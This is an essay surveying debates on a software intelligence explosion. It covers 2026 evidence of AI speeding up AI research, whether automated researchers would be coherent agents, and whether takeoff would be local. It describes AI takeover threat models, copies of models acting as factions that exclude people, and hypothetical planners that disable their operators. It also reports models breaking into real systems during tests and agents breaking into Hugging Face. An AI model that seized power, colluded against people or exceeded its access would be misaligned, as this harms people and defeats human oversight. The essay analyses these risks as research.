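By late 2026, AI was doing enough of the work at leading companies that outsiders could look for feedback in real data. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, it told investors that it "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety policy for dramatic acceleration. It meets this threshold if its AI capabilities advance twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to research, and if automated research is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded that Anthropic had already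 crossed the threshold, based on an investigation by her colleagues at the evaluation organization METR. She wrote that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Anthropic reported that its staff were adding eight times as much code a day as before AI, which might suggest that progress had much more than doubled. From this increase, Thomas Kwa argued in METR's *Notes* that, on standard economic assumptions, coding agents make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

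OpenAI released more direct evidence in November, when it published the pretraining loss of 13 language models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR employee who thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from using computing power more efficiently, as a software explosion would require.

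The sudden change in OpenAI's loss may have a less dramatic explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a forum user's running thread, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had reportedly failed to scale up its pretraining for two years. Around March 2026, it released a model that its president described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the company fixed an old problem, applied two years of ordinary human research, and then used chips it already had. The dates fit well, but gw presents this as the default explanation, not as established fact. If this is right, the change in loss is not evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development.

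Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, released Anthropic's loss curve in December but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

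Reinforcement learning may explain Anthropic's acceleration too. A late-2026 comment by nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, compares OpenAI and Anthropic on a general index of AI capability. OpenAI's rate of improvement roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering, and Anthropic's roughly doubled in late 2025. Observers attributed Anthropic's acceleration to coding agents, but not OpenAI's, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may have made the same improvement later. Epoch AI also found that capabilities accelerated around the arrival of reasoning models, though one of its four measures showed no acceleration.

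The growth equations suggest a way to tell these explanations apart. A company that fixes a fault or adopts a new training method should speed up once and then settle at a new pace. With r above 1 and research largely automated, it should keep speeding up. The straight lines that Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted to OpenAI's data can show a single change of pace but not whether the new pace is itself rising, and there is less than a year of data since February. The test may also become harder to run. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that the abilities that matter most for AI research are getting harder to measure. Companies are also still adding chips, so even a sustained acceleration wouldn't show that software could have produced it alone.

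## Do the models do without coherent agents, or only leave them unmentioned?

Every forecast of a software intelligence explosion begins once a company has an automated researcher. The equations describe how quickly the research goes, but not what kind of system could do it. The automated researcher might therefore be a coherent agent, even though the equations don't mention one.

### Unmentioned, unneeded or ruled out

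A model that doesn't mention coherent agents may still need them for its conclusion to hold, and a conclusion that holds without them doesn't necessarily rule them out. A railway timetable, for example, lists arrival times without mentioning drivers. Most lines need drivers and a few automated ones don't, but the timetable looks the same for both, so it doesn't prove that a line has no drivers.

The growth equations contain no term for coherent agents, and the surrounding text mentions them only in passing, as in Davidson's footnote about AI that automates tasks without being agentic. The models don't rule such agents out either. If every automated researcher were an expected-utility maximizer whose final goal had nothing to do with research, its work would still count as research labour in the equations for as long as it did the work. A growth model is therefore not evidence that advanced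 AI will have no goals of its own.

According to the models, progress will accelerate if AI can do all the research, r is above 1, and the supply of chips allows it. This conclusion doesn't depend on whether the AI is a coherent agent. But a forecast that an explosion *will* happen also requires somebody to build such an AI. If only a coherent agent could do all the research, the forecast would depend on coherent agents.

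Forethought's automated researcher could substitute for any remote research worker and would handle the entire development cycle, from formulating research questions and designing experiments to building, testing and refining new systems. This definition suits an economic model, where labour is a quantity. But human researchers also do things that no job description lists, such as noticing that a project is failing, abandoning a favourite idea, or arguing for more chips. A full substitute would need whichever of these abilities the work requires, and some of them look a lot like those of an agent.

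### Searching for plans that work

In September 2021 Yudkowsky and Richard Ngo, another AI risk researcher, had a series of written conversations about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe. Much of their disagreement applies directly to an automated researcher, though they weren't discussing growth models.

Ngo thought that people might build AIs that understand the world far better than humans do while being much less agentic. He suggested that a system trained only to prove theorems could far surpass human mathematicians without any goals about the world outside mathematics. He argued that humans evolved in conditions that rewarded seeking power, whereas training on scientific problems would reward it much less.

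Yudkowsky accepted some of this. He found it plausible that someone could build a superhuman theorem prover that wasn't agentic, although even a mathematician has goals, such as proving one result on the way to another. He considered science more dangerous, because an AI scientist has to model the real world to form hypotheses about it. It also has to design experiments, which means searching for a set-up whose results would depend on which hypothesis is true.

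Suppose a new language model is better than the last one, and a researcher wants to know whether the data or the training method made the difference. They have to choose training runs that would distinguish the two explanations and that the company can afford. A project that lasts for months involves many such choices, and each depends on what the researcher hopes to know at the end. An AI that couldn't plan in this way wouldn't be a full substitute for the researcher.

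Yudkowsky calls choosing actions by their results "consequentialism", and he thought the danger lay in the search itself, not in anything like desire. He asked people to imagine a paperclip maximizer as a malfunctioning time machine that emits whatever outputs will lead to more paperclips later. The machine has no desires, but it will emit outputs that disable its operators if that would lead to more paperclips. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a forum post, reports a conversation with a similar conclusion: the problem lies in how difficult the search is, though people tend to look for it in the AI that makes the decisions. An "oracle" that only writes plans for people to carry out would have the same problem.

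Ngo proposed a planner that considers only hypothetical situations. Yudkowsky agreed that this might be somewhat safer, if anyone could train one. But if someone gave the planner a description of the real world and called it hypothetical, it would become the dangerous system Ngo hoped to avoid, without any change to its internal workings. An AI company would have a strong reason to do this, because it wants plans for its next training run.

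Yudkowsky also doubted that skill at research would stay confined to research. An engineer can't easily build a system that drives red cars well but can't drive blue ones, because the two skills have too much in common. He thought that training an AI on difficult problems would similarly produce general problem-solving methods, which would also work on people. He ranked writing AI code among the more dangerous uses of a superintelligence, above designing molecular machines.

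The objection, then, is that the growth models rely on agents without mentioning them. On this view, original research over long periods requires a powerful search for plans, and training that produces such a search also produces the skills of a dangerous agent. Hard problems penalize a mind whose parts work against each other, so an AI that is good enough at them will, according to Yudkowsky, have learned to be coherent.

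Yudkowsky presented this as a forecast of what machine learning would find first, not as a logical necessity. When Ngo wrote that an AI able to solve such problems "will need to" search in a general way, Yudkowsky replied that very little is necessary across all possible designs. So even if his objection is right, coherent agency only tends to come with an automated researcher, and the growth models' conclusion doesn't logically require it.

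The forecast also needs an explanation of why AI research isn't like chess. Deep Blue searched for plans that worked too, but only among chess moves. AI research lies somewhere between chess and running a government. Much of it is changing code and checking whether a number goes down, which takes little knowledge of people. But an automated researcher would also work on a company's computers, read its staff's messages and help decide what its successors are like. This is a good reason to expect it to know far more about the world than a chess program does.

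Powerful search still doesn't imply coherence, since an AI that takes its goals from its instructions could search just as hard for opposite things on different days. Being able to do something is also different from being in the habit of doing it. The objection gives good reason to expect an automated researcher to have a dangerous agent's skills, and some reason to expect it to be coherent within a project. It doesn't establish that the researcher would have one preference ranking for everything it does, or a goal that lasts from one project to the next.

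### Byrnes's different kind of AI

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, defends both halves of the older view. He expects AI to go very quickly from unimpressive to superintelligent, and the result to be ruthless. But he doesn't think large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots and agents, will ever become superintelligent. He expects superintelligence to come from a different type of AI that learns roughly the way the brain does.

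His evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human cortex, which consists of about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building the brain fit into a small genome, and people invented farming, science and rockets with the same brain design. Byrnes infers that there is a fairly simple core of intelligence that nobody has discovered yet. He guesses that once someone discovers it, training a human-level AI from scratch will take something like a single gaming graphics card. He forecasts that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take between 0 and 30 person-years of research, which he contrasts with the millions of person-years in the scenario *AI 2027*.

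In a later post, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes says the system he worries about is roughly a model-based reinforcement-learning agent. It learns how the world works, uses this knowledge to predict the results of its actions, and learns which results bring reward. He thinks such an agent would differ from a language model as much as a human differs from a frogfish.

Byrnes predicts both a very fast takeoff and a ruthless agent, but he derives each separately from the type of algorithm he expects. Its simple, efficient core would make progress fast, and learning from reward would make the system ruthless. His takeoff doesn't need AI to improve AI, since a few people could do the remaining research. His view therefore gives little support to the claim that the growth models implicitly assume an agent, because his takeoff doesn't depend on the feedback loop they describe.

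His doubts about language models do bear on the loop. If he is right that they can't carry out long, open-ended projects on their own, then no language model could be a full automated researcher, and the first system to qualify might be the ruthless agent he describes. A comment under his later post makes a similar argument about a box of AIs that has to match what human civilization created over centuries. Either a ruthless consequentialist agent goes into the box, or one develops while the box runs, or the AIs can't do it.

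If this were true, it would undermine both the growth models' numbers and the models' neutrality about agents. Researchers estimated r from software such as image classifiers and chess programs, and these estimates would be a poor guide to an algorithm that needs a tiny fraction of the computing power. But Byrnes's test for general intelligence is harder than the models require. He asks whether AI could found a company and grow its revenue to a billion dollars a year with no human help. An automated researcher only has to do AI research at an existing company, with managers who can redirect it.

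Language models also do much more of that research now than when Byrnes compared them to useful tools such as search engines. It is still unclear whether they can do original work. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that two leading models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, so his doubts about their originality are still reasonable.

### Drexler's services

The most developed case for an explosion without a central agent is Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), published by the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Drexler argues that the concept of a rational agent began as an idealized picture of human decision-makers, and that writers on superintelligence carried it over to machines. He suggests looking at AI as an industry, in which research and development produces systems that provide services by performing tasks.

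AI research is made up of tasks, so AI can automate it too. Drexler calls this the most direct path to an intelligence explosion, and thinks self-transforming AI agents have no natural role in it. One system might propose changes to a training method, while another writes the code, a third runs the experiment, and a fourth checks the analysis. People choose which products to develop. Each improvement makes the next one easier to find, but no single system improves itself or needs a goal beyond its own task.

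Drexler's picture still includes agents, as one type of product among many. A customer might want a system that acts on its own for weeks, and the industry could supply it. But Drexler claims that progress doesn't depend on such products. He also expects that as strongly self-modifying agents become easier to build, there will be less reason to build them, because the rest of the industry will already provide superhuman services.

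Each service might count as a rational agent by von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which Drexler notes a trivial agent can easily satisfy. But rational agents need not maximize any utility function as a group. The industry Drexler describes could therefore undergo an intelligence explosion without being a coherent agent.

Yudkowsky's argument about search applies here too. If finding a much better training method requires a powerful search, dividing the search among four systems doesn't make it less powerful, and the combined output might be as dangerous as a single agent's plan. Drexler partly answers this by arguing that optimization can be a constraint, because pressure to do one bounded task very well leaves a system less room for anything else. Modelling its managers' weaknesses wouldn't help a service find faster ways to multiply matrices. This argument is convincing for matrix multiplication,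 but much less so for deciding what a laboratory should study next year. Drexler also grants that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and that the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need further study.

In 2023, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, he wrote that his abstract model still fitted reality quite well but that language models had diverged far from anything he had anticipated. Companies now use one general model for the separate tasks of proposing a change, writing the code, running the experiment and checking the analysis. If the model had a preference that showed up in all four tasks, dividing the work would not cancel it out. The case for an explosion without a coherent agent therefore now depends more on how a general model behaves across tasks than on how an industry divides its work.

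### Coherence by degrees

Much of this debate assumes that a system is either a coherent agent or not. In the forum post *Contra "Strong Coherence"*, DragonGod (2023) reserves the term "strong coherence" for a system whose decisions approximately maximize one fixed utility function over states of the world. DragonGod argues that no human or animal is like this, and that deep learning seems unlikely to produce such a system. Intelligent creatures are more accurately described as having values that influence their decisions in particular contexts. Fear, play and friendship evolved because they helped animals survive and reproduce, but animals don't drop them whenever they stop serving that purpose.

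Hägele and colleagues offer a mathematical reason for the same view. Almost none of the possible systems that develop step by step behave as optimizers of a single fixed goal, so nobody should expect an AI to become one without considerable effort. This counting argument is weak by itself, because almost none of those systems can write working software either, yet companies have trained some that can. The conclusion depends on whether training pushes towards a fixed goal as strongly as it does towards working software.

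One of the comments on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* takes a position between the two camps. The commenter expects AI agents to be goal-directed, and expects their various values to interfere with one another less and less as they resolve conflicts over what they care about most. But the commenter sees no reason for them to become utility maximizers in everything, since that would mean changing themselves in ways their present values oppose. DragonGod similarly asks readers whether they would take a pill that turned them into an expected-utility maximizer with one simple goal. Yudkowsky also imagined a mind that learns to stop working against itself, but he thought it could only end up as a utility maximizer, while the commenter expects agents to stop well short of that. Since no coherence theorem forces them to go further, the commenter's view seems more likely for a system that is only as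 consistent as its work requires.

Another commenter argues that an agent with loose, shifting values may never turn itself into a maximizer but could still build one. One crude method is to put a capable model inside a loop that generates plans, scores them against a fixed goal and carries out the best. DragonGod replies that people don't know how to design a competent maximizer and can produce intelligent systems only by training them. This may be true of people now, but the problem is more serious for an automated researcher than for anyone else, because its purpose is to discover ways of building AI that people don't know. An explosion could therefore begin without any coherent agent and produce one later, either because someone asks for it or by accident.

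### Measuring consistency

Researchers have begun to measure how coherent language models are, and two prominent studies appear to contradict each other. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) found that models' preferences become more consistent as models get larger. Hägele and colleagues found that models' errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer.

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed pairs of these to 23 models, 18 of them open-source, and asked which outcome each model would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair several times in both orders, then gave every outcome x an average utility μ and a spread σ that best explained the choices:

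P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ).

The cumulative normal distribution, Φ, turns the difference into a probability. If x is 1 unit better than y on average, the model should choose x about 92% of the time when both spreads are 0.5, but only about 64% of the time when both are 2.

This formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a cycle like the one that cost the professor her money, compared with the 25% expected if a coin toss settled each pair. Larger models also valued gambles closer to the probability-weighted average utility of their prizes, as an expected-utility maximizer would. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60%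 of the time.

These are striking results for systems that nobody deliberately trained to have a utility function, but the method may make models look more coherent than they are. A model that always picks the first option will appear indifferent, because the researchers combine the answers from both orders of the options. Models also can't answer that they prefer neither option, so the method can't directly show whether they have preferential gaps.

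Some of the study's own findings are evidence against full coherence. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted hyperbolic discounting, in which the value of money falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. Larger models tended to fit this pattern better. People discount in much the same way, and it leads them to change their minds. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later prefer $100 that day to $110 the next. A bookie could charge them to switch to the $110 and later charge them to switch back. Larger models may therefore be more consistent in their preferences at any one moment but still predictably inconsistent over time.

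Hägele and colleagues measured how models fail at a set task. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, two small OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family science questions, general-knowledge questions, software faults to repair and questions about AI safety. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another. The researchers measure incoherence as variance divided by total error. Suppose a coding agent passes a test in 60% of its attempts. If a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the total error is 0.4. The bias is also 0.4, which contributes 0.16 when squared, and the variance contributes the other 0.24, so 60% of the error is random.

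The random share grew with length, and not only because longer tasks are usually harder. When the researchers divided the answers to each question into a shorter half and a longer half, the longer answers were much more erratic, although the two halves were about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were less random on easy questions. On the hardest questions, the random share stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy.

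An experiment with small networks gives a hint of why. The researchers trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got bigger, their systematic errors shrank faster than random ones. They seemed to learn where to go before they learned to move there steadily. In 2021, Ngo imagined a similar case in which an AI scientist trained on experiments lasting hours or days loses track of what it is doing after a week or a month.

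If a coding agent fails a test on every attempt, its errors are all systematic. Its random share is zero, so it counts as perfectly coherent by this measure. It may be pursuing the wrong goal, but more likely it can't solve the problem, so a low score is not evidence of a hidden purpose. A high score also doesn't mean that a model is unreliable overall. If a model's total error falls from 40 to 10 while the random share rises from 50% to 80%, it becomes more incoherent by this measure, even though its random errors fall from 20 to 8 and its systematic errors from 20 to 2.

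Both studies can be right because they measure different things. Mazeika and colleagues average over many short answers to find a model's typical ranking, and they include variation between the answers in the spread σ. Hägele and colleagues study that kind of variation in tasks where mistakes can build up over many steps. A person may know which city they most want to live in and still get lost driving there. A larger model could easily have clearer preferences and also behave inconsistently on a long task.

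A laboratory could still make steady progress in AI research with models that are individually erratic. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers divides the variance by roughly the number of answers. They point out that this is impractical for actions in the world that can't be undone, but a laboratory can undo most of what happens in AI research. It can run an experiment twice, have one copy of a model check another's code, and throw away the failures.

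Neither study tests for lasting goals. A model's stated preferences about parrots and property rights may have little influence on what it does when it has work to finish, and questions with a known right answer can't be used to find out what it would do if it were free to choose. Hägele and colleagues also warn that random errors may matter less in future. A highly capable model trained on a badly chosen objective may pursue that objective very consistently. Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests, and in September 2026 the company concluded from these incidents that the models had pursued their assigned tasks recklessly. A model can do this without a goal that outlasts the task, so the conclusion supports worries about powerful search more than it supports the coherent-agent assumption.

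### What would show that they come apart

The clearest evidence that research ability doesn't require coherence would be a system that can do research but lacks coherence. It would have to do everything in Forethought's definition, including choosing its own research questions and running projects for months, and make discoveries that match those of good human researchers. Today's models can't yet do all of this.

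The system would also have to fail tests of coherence that are harder than choosing between A and B. Researchers could check whether it has preferential gaps by improving one option slightly and seeing whether its choices change. They could give it real resources and see whether its choices about money, computing power and its own future fit together from one project to the next. They would have to decide beforehand which outcomes count as the same. If the system kept its gaps and contradictions for several generations while its research improved, the hidden-agent objection would fail, at least for that type of AI. Such a case would show only that an incoherent researcher is possible, and other training methods might still produce a coherent one.

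An experiment could look for the opposite result before a full automated researcher exists. A laboratory could train one copy of a model on long research projects and another on a similar amount of short, unrelated tasks, without rewarding either for consistent preferences. It could then compare how consistent each copy's choices were in areas that had nothing to do with the training. If the research copy became much more coherent, and longer projects made the difference larger, this would be direct evidence that training AI to do research also tends to make it a coherent agent.

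## One system or many

A company with an automated researcher would run many copies of it, and its rivals would soon have automated researchers too. A third belief, called locality, is that takeoff nevertheless happens inside one system, which pulls far ahead of everything else. People easily confuse locality with the other two beliefs because the usual story, in which an AI decides to improve itself and soon surpasses humanity, contains all three. But a whole industry could accelerate together, a coherent agent could be one of thousands, and one company could pull ahead with models that contradict each other.

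### The toolmaker that takes over the world

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky began with an imaginary company, UberTool. It makes tools that help it make better tools, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to emerge only when its costs are low enough to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. He thought such bursts of mutual improvement usually run out quickly, and that at most three in history had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

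Of the people Hanson knew, Douglas Engelbart had come closest to building a rapidly improving set of tools. Engelbart proposed in 1962 to do this with computers, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the first mouse they had ever seen, along with video conferencing, email and hypertext. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation for the project's failure was that good tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs should do any better.

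Hanson also listed factors that affect the size of the winner's lead in a competition. Leads are larger when earlier wins make later ones easier, or when quality depends on a few crucial choices. They are smaller when information leaks, competitors share standards, and firms buy from each other. Our form of life seems to have eliminated every other form on Earth, but farming and industry produced much less lopsided results, which Hanson attributed mainly to information leaking more.

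Yudkowsky agreed with every factor and added several, including how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next improvement. He thought this helped explain why human brains took over and Engelbart's team didn't. He also objected that Hanson had used "friendliness" to describe how evenly matched competitors are, which is separate from whether their values are good. A mind more powerful than any other could still leave people alone if it had good values.

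### Two extreme scenarios

In 2013 Yudkowsky asked why the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead, and answered that knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could easily import what others had already discovered. But the ancestors of humans left chimpanzees behind, because their genetic improvements couldn't spread to chimpanzees. He then described two extremes for an intelligence explosion.

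| Condition | Extremely local takeoff | Extremely global takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AIs | So varied that projects can't cheaply share improvements | So similar that AIs freely trade code and knowledge |
| Secrecy | Leading projects keep most research to themselves | Projects keep few secrets, because selling an innovation pays better |
| Leading projects | Relatively few | A great many |
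| Source of improvement | A basic algorithmic advance that one project hasn't shared | The world economy of AIs, or academics who publish |
| Unity | The AI stays one process with coherent overall goals as it spreads to more hardware | Large AIs split into parts with their own local goals |
| Size of the lead | A late spike in ability turns a lead of days into a gulf | Leads stay small, and those who fall behind catch up cheaply |
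| Result | One AI can restrict or shut down all its rivals | AIs trade a lot, and nobody coordinates the whole |

The local scenario's condition about unity requires the AI to remain a "unified optimization process capable of pursuing coherent overall goals", which is close to a definition of a coherent agent. A project could meet all the other conditions and still end up with an enormous collection of AI systems that never act together.

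Yudkowsky doubted that large minds must split into bickering parts. He wrote that people quarrel in groups for evolutionary reasons, but that insect colonies with a shared genetic destiny and the neurons in one brain don't seem to have the same problem. These examples show that a large system can stay unified, but not that a company will build one that does.

He leaned towards the local scenario mainly because he expected large returns. In a deliberately absurd example, an AI finds a trick that makes it superintelligent within five seconds. No rival is likely to find the same trick in that time, so the AI wins whatever the other conditions are. It also has no reason to sell the trick to anyone with different goals, even for a billion dollars, because it can gain far more by keeping it secret. This motive for secrecy depends on the AI being an agent that wants the future for itself, whereas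 a company might well accept the billion dollars.

Yudkowsky didn't think the global scenario was impossible. Open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared ideas, and this moved him significantly towards Hanson's view. But he didn't think the global scenario was necessarily safer. New algorithms can't easily run on human brains, so people might be left out of the boom, much as North Koreans are left out of world trade. But if one AI in a million cared about people, one millionth of the universe would go to purposes that people value, which he thought was quite a lot.

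### The conditions in 2026

AI development today is a mixture of the two extremes. As in the local scenario, a handful of companies lead and publish little about how they train their best models, but their secrets don't last. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that AI advances have historically spread quickly. It predicts that other companies, and eventually models that anyone can download, will match the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, which Anthropic initially made available only to selected organizations. In the local scenario, a lead of seven days could be decisive, yet OpenAI's apparent head start of about a year with reasoning models didn't give it an insurmountable lead.

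The condition about design is partly met. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, so a training method that works at one company will often work at another. But a company can't copy what one model has learned about chemistry into a different one. It has to train its own model on suitable data, as Yudkowsky expected in a local takeoff.

The main source of improvement fits neither scenario, since companies train each new model with a growing amount of help from earlier ones.

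The late spike hasn't happened. Chan and colleagues describe the last few years' progress as rapid but largely steady. Yudkowsky suggested that the spike might come when an AI could predict protein structures well enough to build molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, but it was a specialized program that couldn't use the result to improve itself.

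Growth equations show how a small lead could become a large one. In the case that Chan and colleagues work through, each doubling of software quality comes sooner than the last. If a rival follows one month behind the leader, the leader's software is about 15% better at first and about 3.4 times as good after 17 months, even though the rival is still only a month behind. With a lead of one week, the leader's software would be about 1.4 times as good by then, which seems too little to shut down every competitor. The gap would keep widening as the doublings got shorter, unless the leader's methods leaked or software approached its limits.

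Unity is the hardest condition to judge. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face coordinated with each other, so copies of today's models can act together on a task. But there is little evidence that they share a goal that lasts beyond the task.

### Millions of copies

The recent growth models are local in the sense that they usually place the explosion inside a single company, but they don't describe a single mind. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Davidson says that perhaps only "double digits" of top human researchers drive the biggest innovations in AI today. A company with an automated researcher could run thousands or millions of copies. The article compares this to replacing one family with a city the size of New York, with everyone working on better models around the clock. The copies need chips and access to one another's results, but they don't need to want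 the same thing.

A newer model, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli 2026), also measures the work AI does rather than the number of separate minds. It separates two ways in which AI progress speeds up AI research. More capable AI can do a larger share of the research tasks, and more efficient AI gets more done per unit of computing power on the tasks it already does. A software intelligence explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. It occurs in 49% of the simulations. Recent gains in capability look fast enough, but gains in efficiency are close to the required rate and could fall on either side of it. Uncertainty about efficiency gains affects the result more than uncertainty about all the other parameters combined.

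*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that more copies of an AI could divide up routine work, such as tuning and optimizing code, but couldn't shorten the chain of thought that leads to new architectures and theories. Thinking faster would still help, since an AI that thought 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of such work in a few days. On this view, the 900-fold increase in labour that Davidson and Houlden assume would amount to only a 30-fold increase for the most original work, because only the AIs' speed would help.

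The objection seems too strong, because a thousand researchers each trying a different idea will usually find a good one sooner than one researcher trying them in turn. But if it is even partly right, a few very fast minds would matter more than a crowd, and that would be somewhat closer to the older picture of a single AI.

An explosion inside one company could also be hard to see from outside. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) distinguishes how fast capabilities improve from how fast they change the economy. A laboratory could make years of progress in months before releasing anything, and outsiders would know little about it until the release.

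How local the explosion is depends partly on what has to improve. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* expects one driven by software alone to happen first in the United States and to concentrate power among the owners of AI chips and algorithms. If chip technology also has to improve, countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would share the power. If the explosion also depends on building far more chips, China and the Gulf states may be heavily involved, because they have strong industry and looser regulation.

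### When self-improvement produces one winner

An AI that can improve itself may compound its advantage until it leaves the others behind. Benjamin Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* shows that this outcome depends on two further assumptions: self-improvement is the fastest route to a better AI, and the gains stay inside the project. If an AI can improve faster by trading, its progress depends on the rest of the economy. If projects share their algorithms or license them for a fee, anyone can assemble a leading AI whenever it is profitable.

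In Hoffman's model, an AI project can use its intelligence to write better software for itself or to earn money for hardware. Let S be the quality of its software, H its stock of hardware, and A the share of its effort that goes into software. In one version, intelligence is

I = S^α × H^β,

where α and β measure how much software and hardware contribute. S grows in proportion to A × I, and H in proportion to (1 − A) × I. The fastest growth comes from setting A to α/(α + β). If software and hardware contribute equally, the project spends half its effort earning money, and if α is twice β, it spends a third. Cheaper hardware doesn't change the split.

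Growth explodes if α + β is greater than 1, but this condition doesn't determine whether this happens in one project or many. Hoffman assumes that each AI designs its own software, so S is private. If rivals could buy or copy S, they could grow in the same way.

Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED*, reaches the same conclusion while defending the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He accepts that an extremely rapid takeoff might let the first system seize everything, but sees no reason why several AIs couldn't take off roughly in parallel, as they do in his 2016 novel *Crystal Society*. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the 2025 book, still seems to lean towards expecting a single winner. But the book also includes a scenario in which thousands of superhuman machines wait for the right day to act, and its online supplement describes the number of AIs as "a hard call".

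### Takeover in a world of many AIs

If several AIs rapidly become more capable at the same time, each may be unable to seize control alone. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* argues that the classic accounts of AI risk rely heavily on the assumption that AIs could take over the world very easily and in many different ways. An AI whose attempt might fail has to weigh trying against what it could gain by cooperating.

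*Tales of Takeover in CCF World* (Alexander, 2023) collects stories set in the world of Davidson's compute-centric framework (CCF), told by people involved in the framework. In one, companies hand most of the economy to millions of AIs that want almost what people want. One AI might drug people to make them happy, while another might give them hardships to make their lives meaningful. If people are very lucky, the AIs' values vary so much that the AIs keep property rights and the law to settle their differences. People end up like Native Americans in the modern United States, poor and with little power but protected by the same laws as everyone else. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave something like this a 5% chance of working.

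Alexander considers three things that might protect people from a worse outcome. The AIs might have scruples. People could threaten to do more damage than their remaining property is worth, though this threat would weaken as AI became more powerful. Weaker groups of AIs might also defend human rights because they feared they would be next.

This last protection works best if there are many groups. Kokotajlo expected three to ten companies to train large base models, and thought all the copies of one model might share its values. The copies could then act as a single faction, and a few factions could make treaties that left people out. People would have more room to bargain if companies gave each copy different values, but Kokotajlo thought encouraging this would help only a little.

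A world of many AIs also allows remedies that would fail against a single dominant one. A government could offer amnesty to any AI that admitted to having the wrong goals, and give it some of what it wanted, such as its own data centre with free electricity. An AI that could take over the world would refuse, but one that faced careful supervision and strong rivals might accept. Kokotajlo's main worry was that people would break the promise.

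People might keep building AIs even after they see the danger. Alexander points out that Native American leaders understood the threat from Europeans, yet one side in a civil war would invite the British in and the other would then turn to the French. To keep up with each other, the United States and China could similarly give more power to AIs they don't trust.

These stories abandon locality. They require AIs with goals that last beyond a single task, since an AI without such goals would have nothing to bargain for, but they don't require an expected-utility maximizer. Alexander thought such goals could arise without any great advance, and gave the example of AutoGPT, a program that asks a chatbot for a plan and then feeds each step back to it. When someone told one copy to destroy the world, it searched for nuclear weapons, failed to get them, and then tried to gather Twitter followers.

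### Takeover by people

Even if the AIs have no lasting goals, or exactly the goals their developers intended, the people who give them orders could still use them to seize power. A coup usually needs many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. A leader with enough obedient AI workers would need far fewer people.

*AI-enabled coups*, a forum post announcing Forethought's 2025 report on the subject, calls the risk of such coups comparable in importance to AI takeover but much more neglected. The post argues that the two could happen in very similar ways. It suggests that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to first stage a coup in whichever country leads in superhuman AI, probably the United States.

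AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* describes a scenario in which developers have learned to give AIs the goals they intend, but checking which goals an AI has is harder, so nobody discovers the CEO's plot in time. The project's members put the probability that a CEO uses AI to become a dictator at 2% to 20%, provided that AI itself doesn't take over first, and think it is higher if a small group could share power. These are guesses, but they suggest that solving the problem of AI goals would still leave a serious danger of a human takeover, and could increase it, since a plotter needs AIs that reliably obey.

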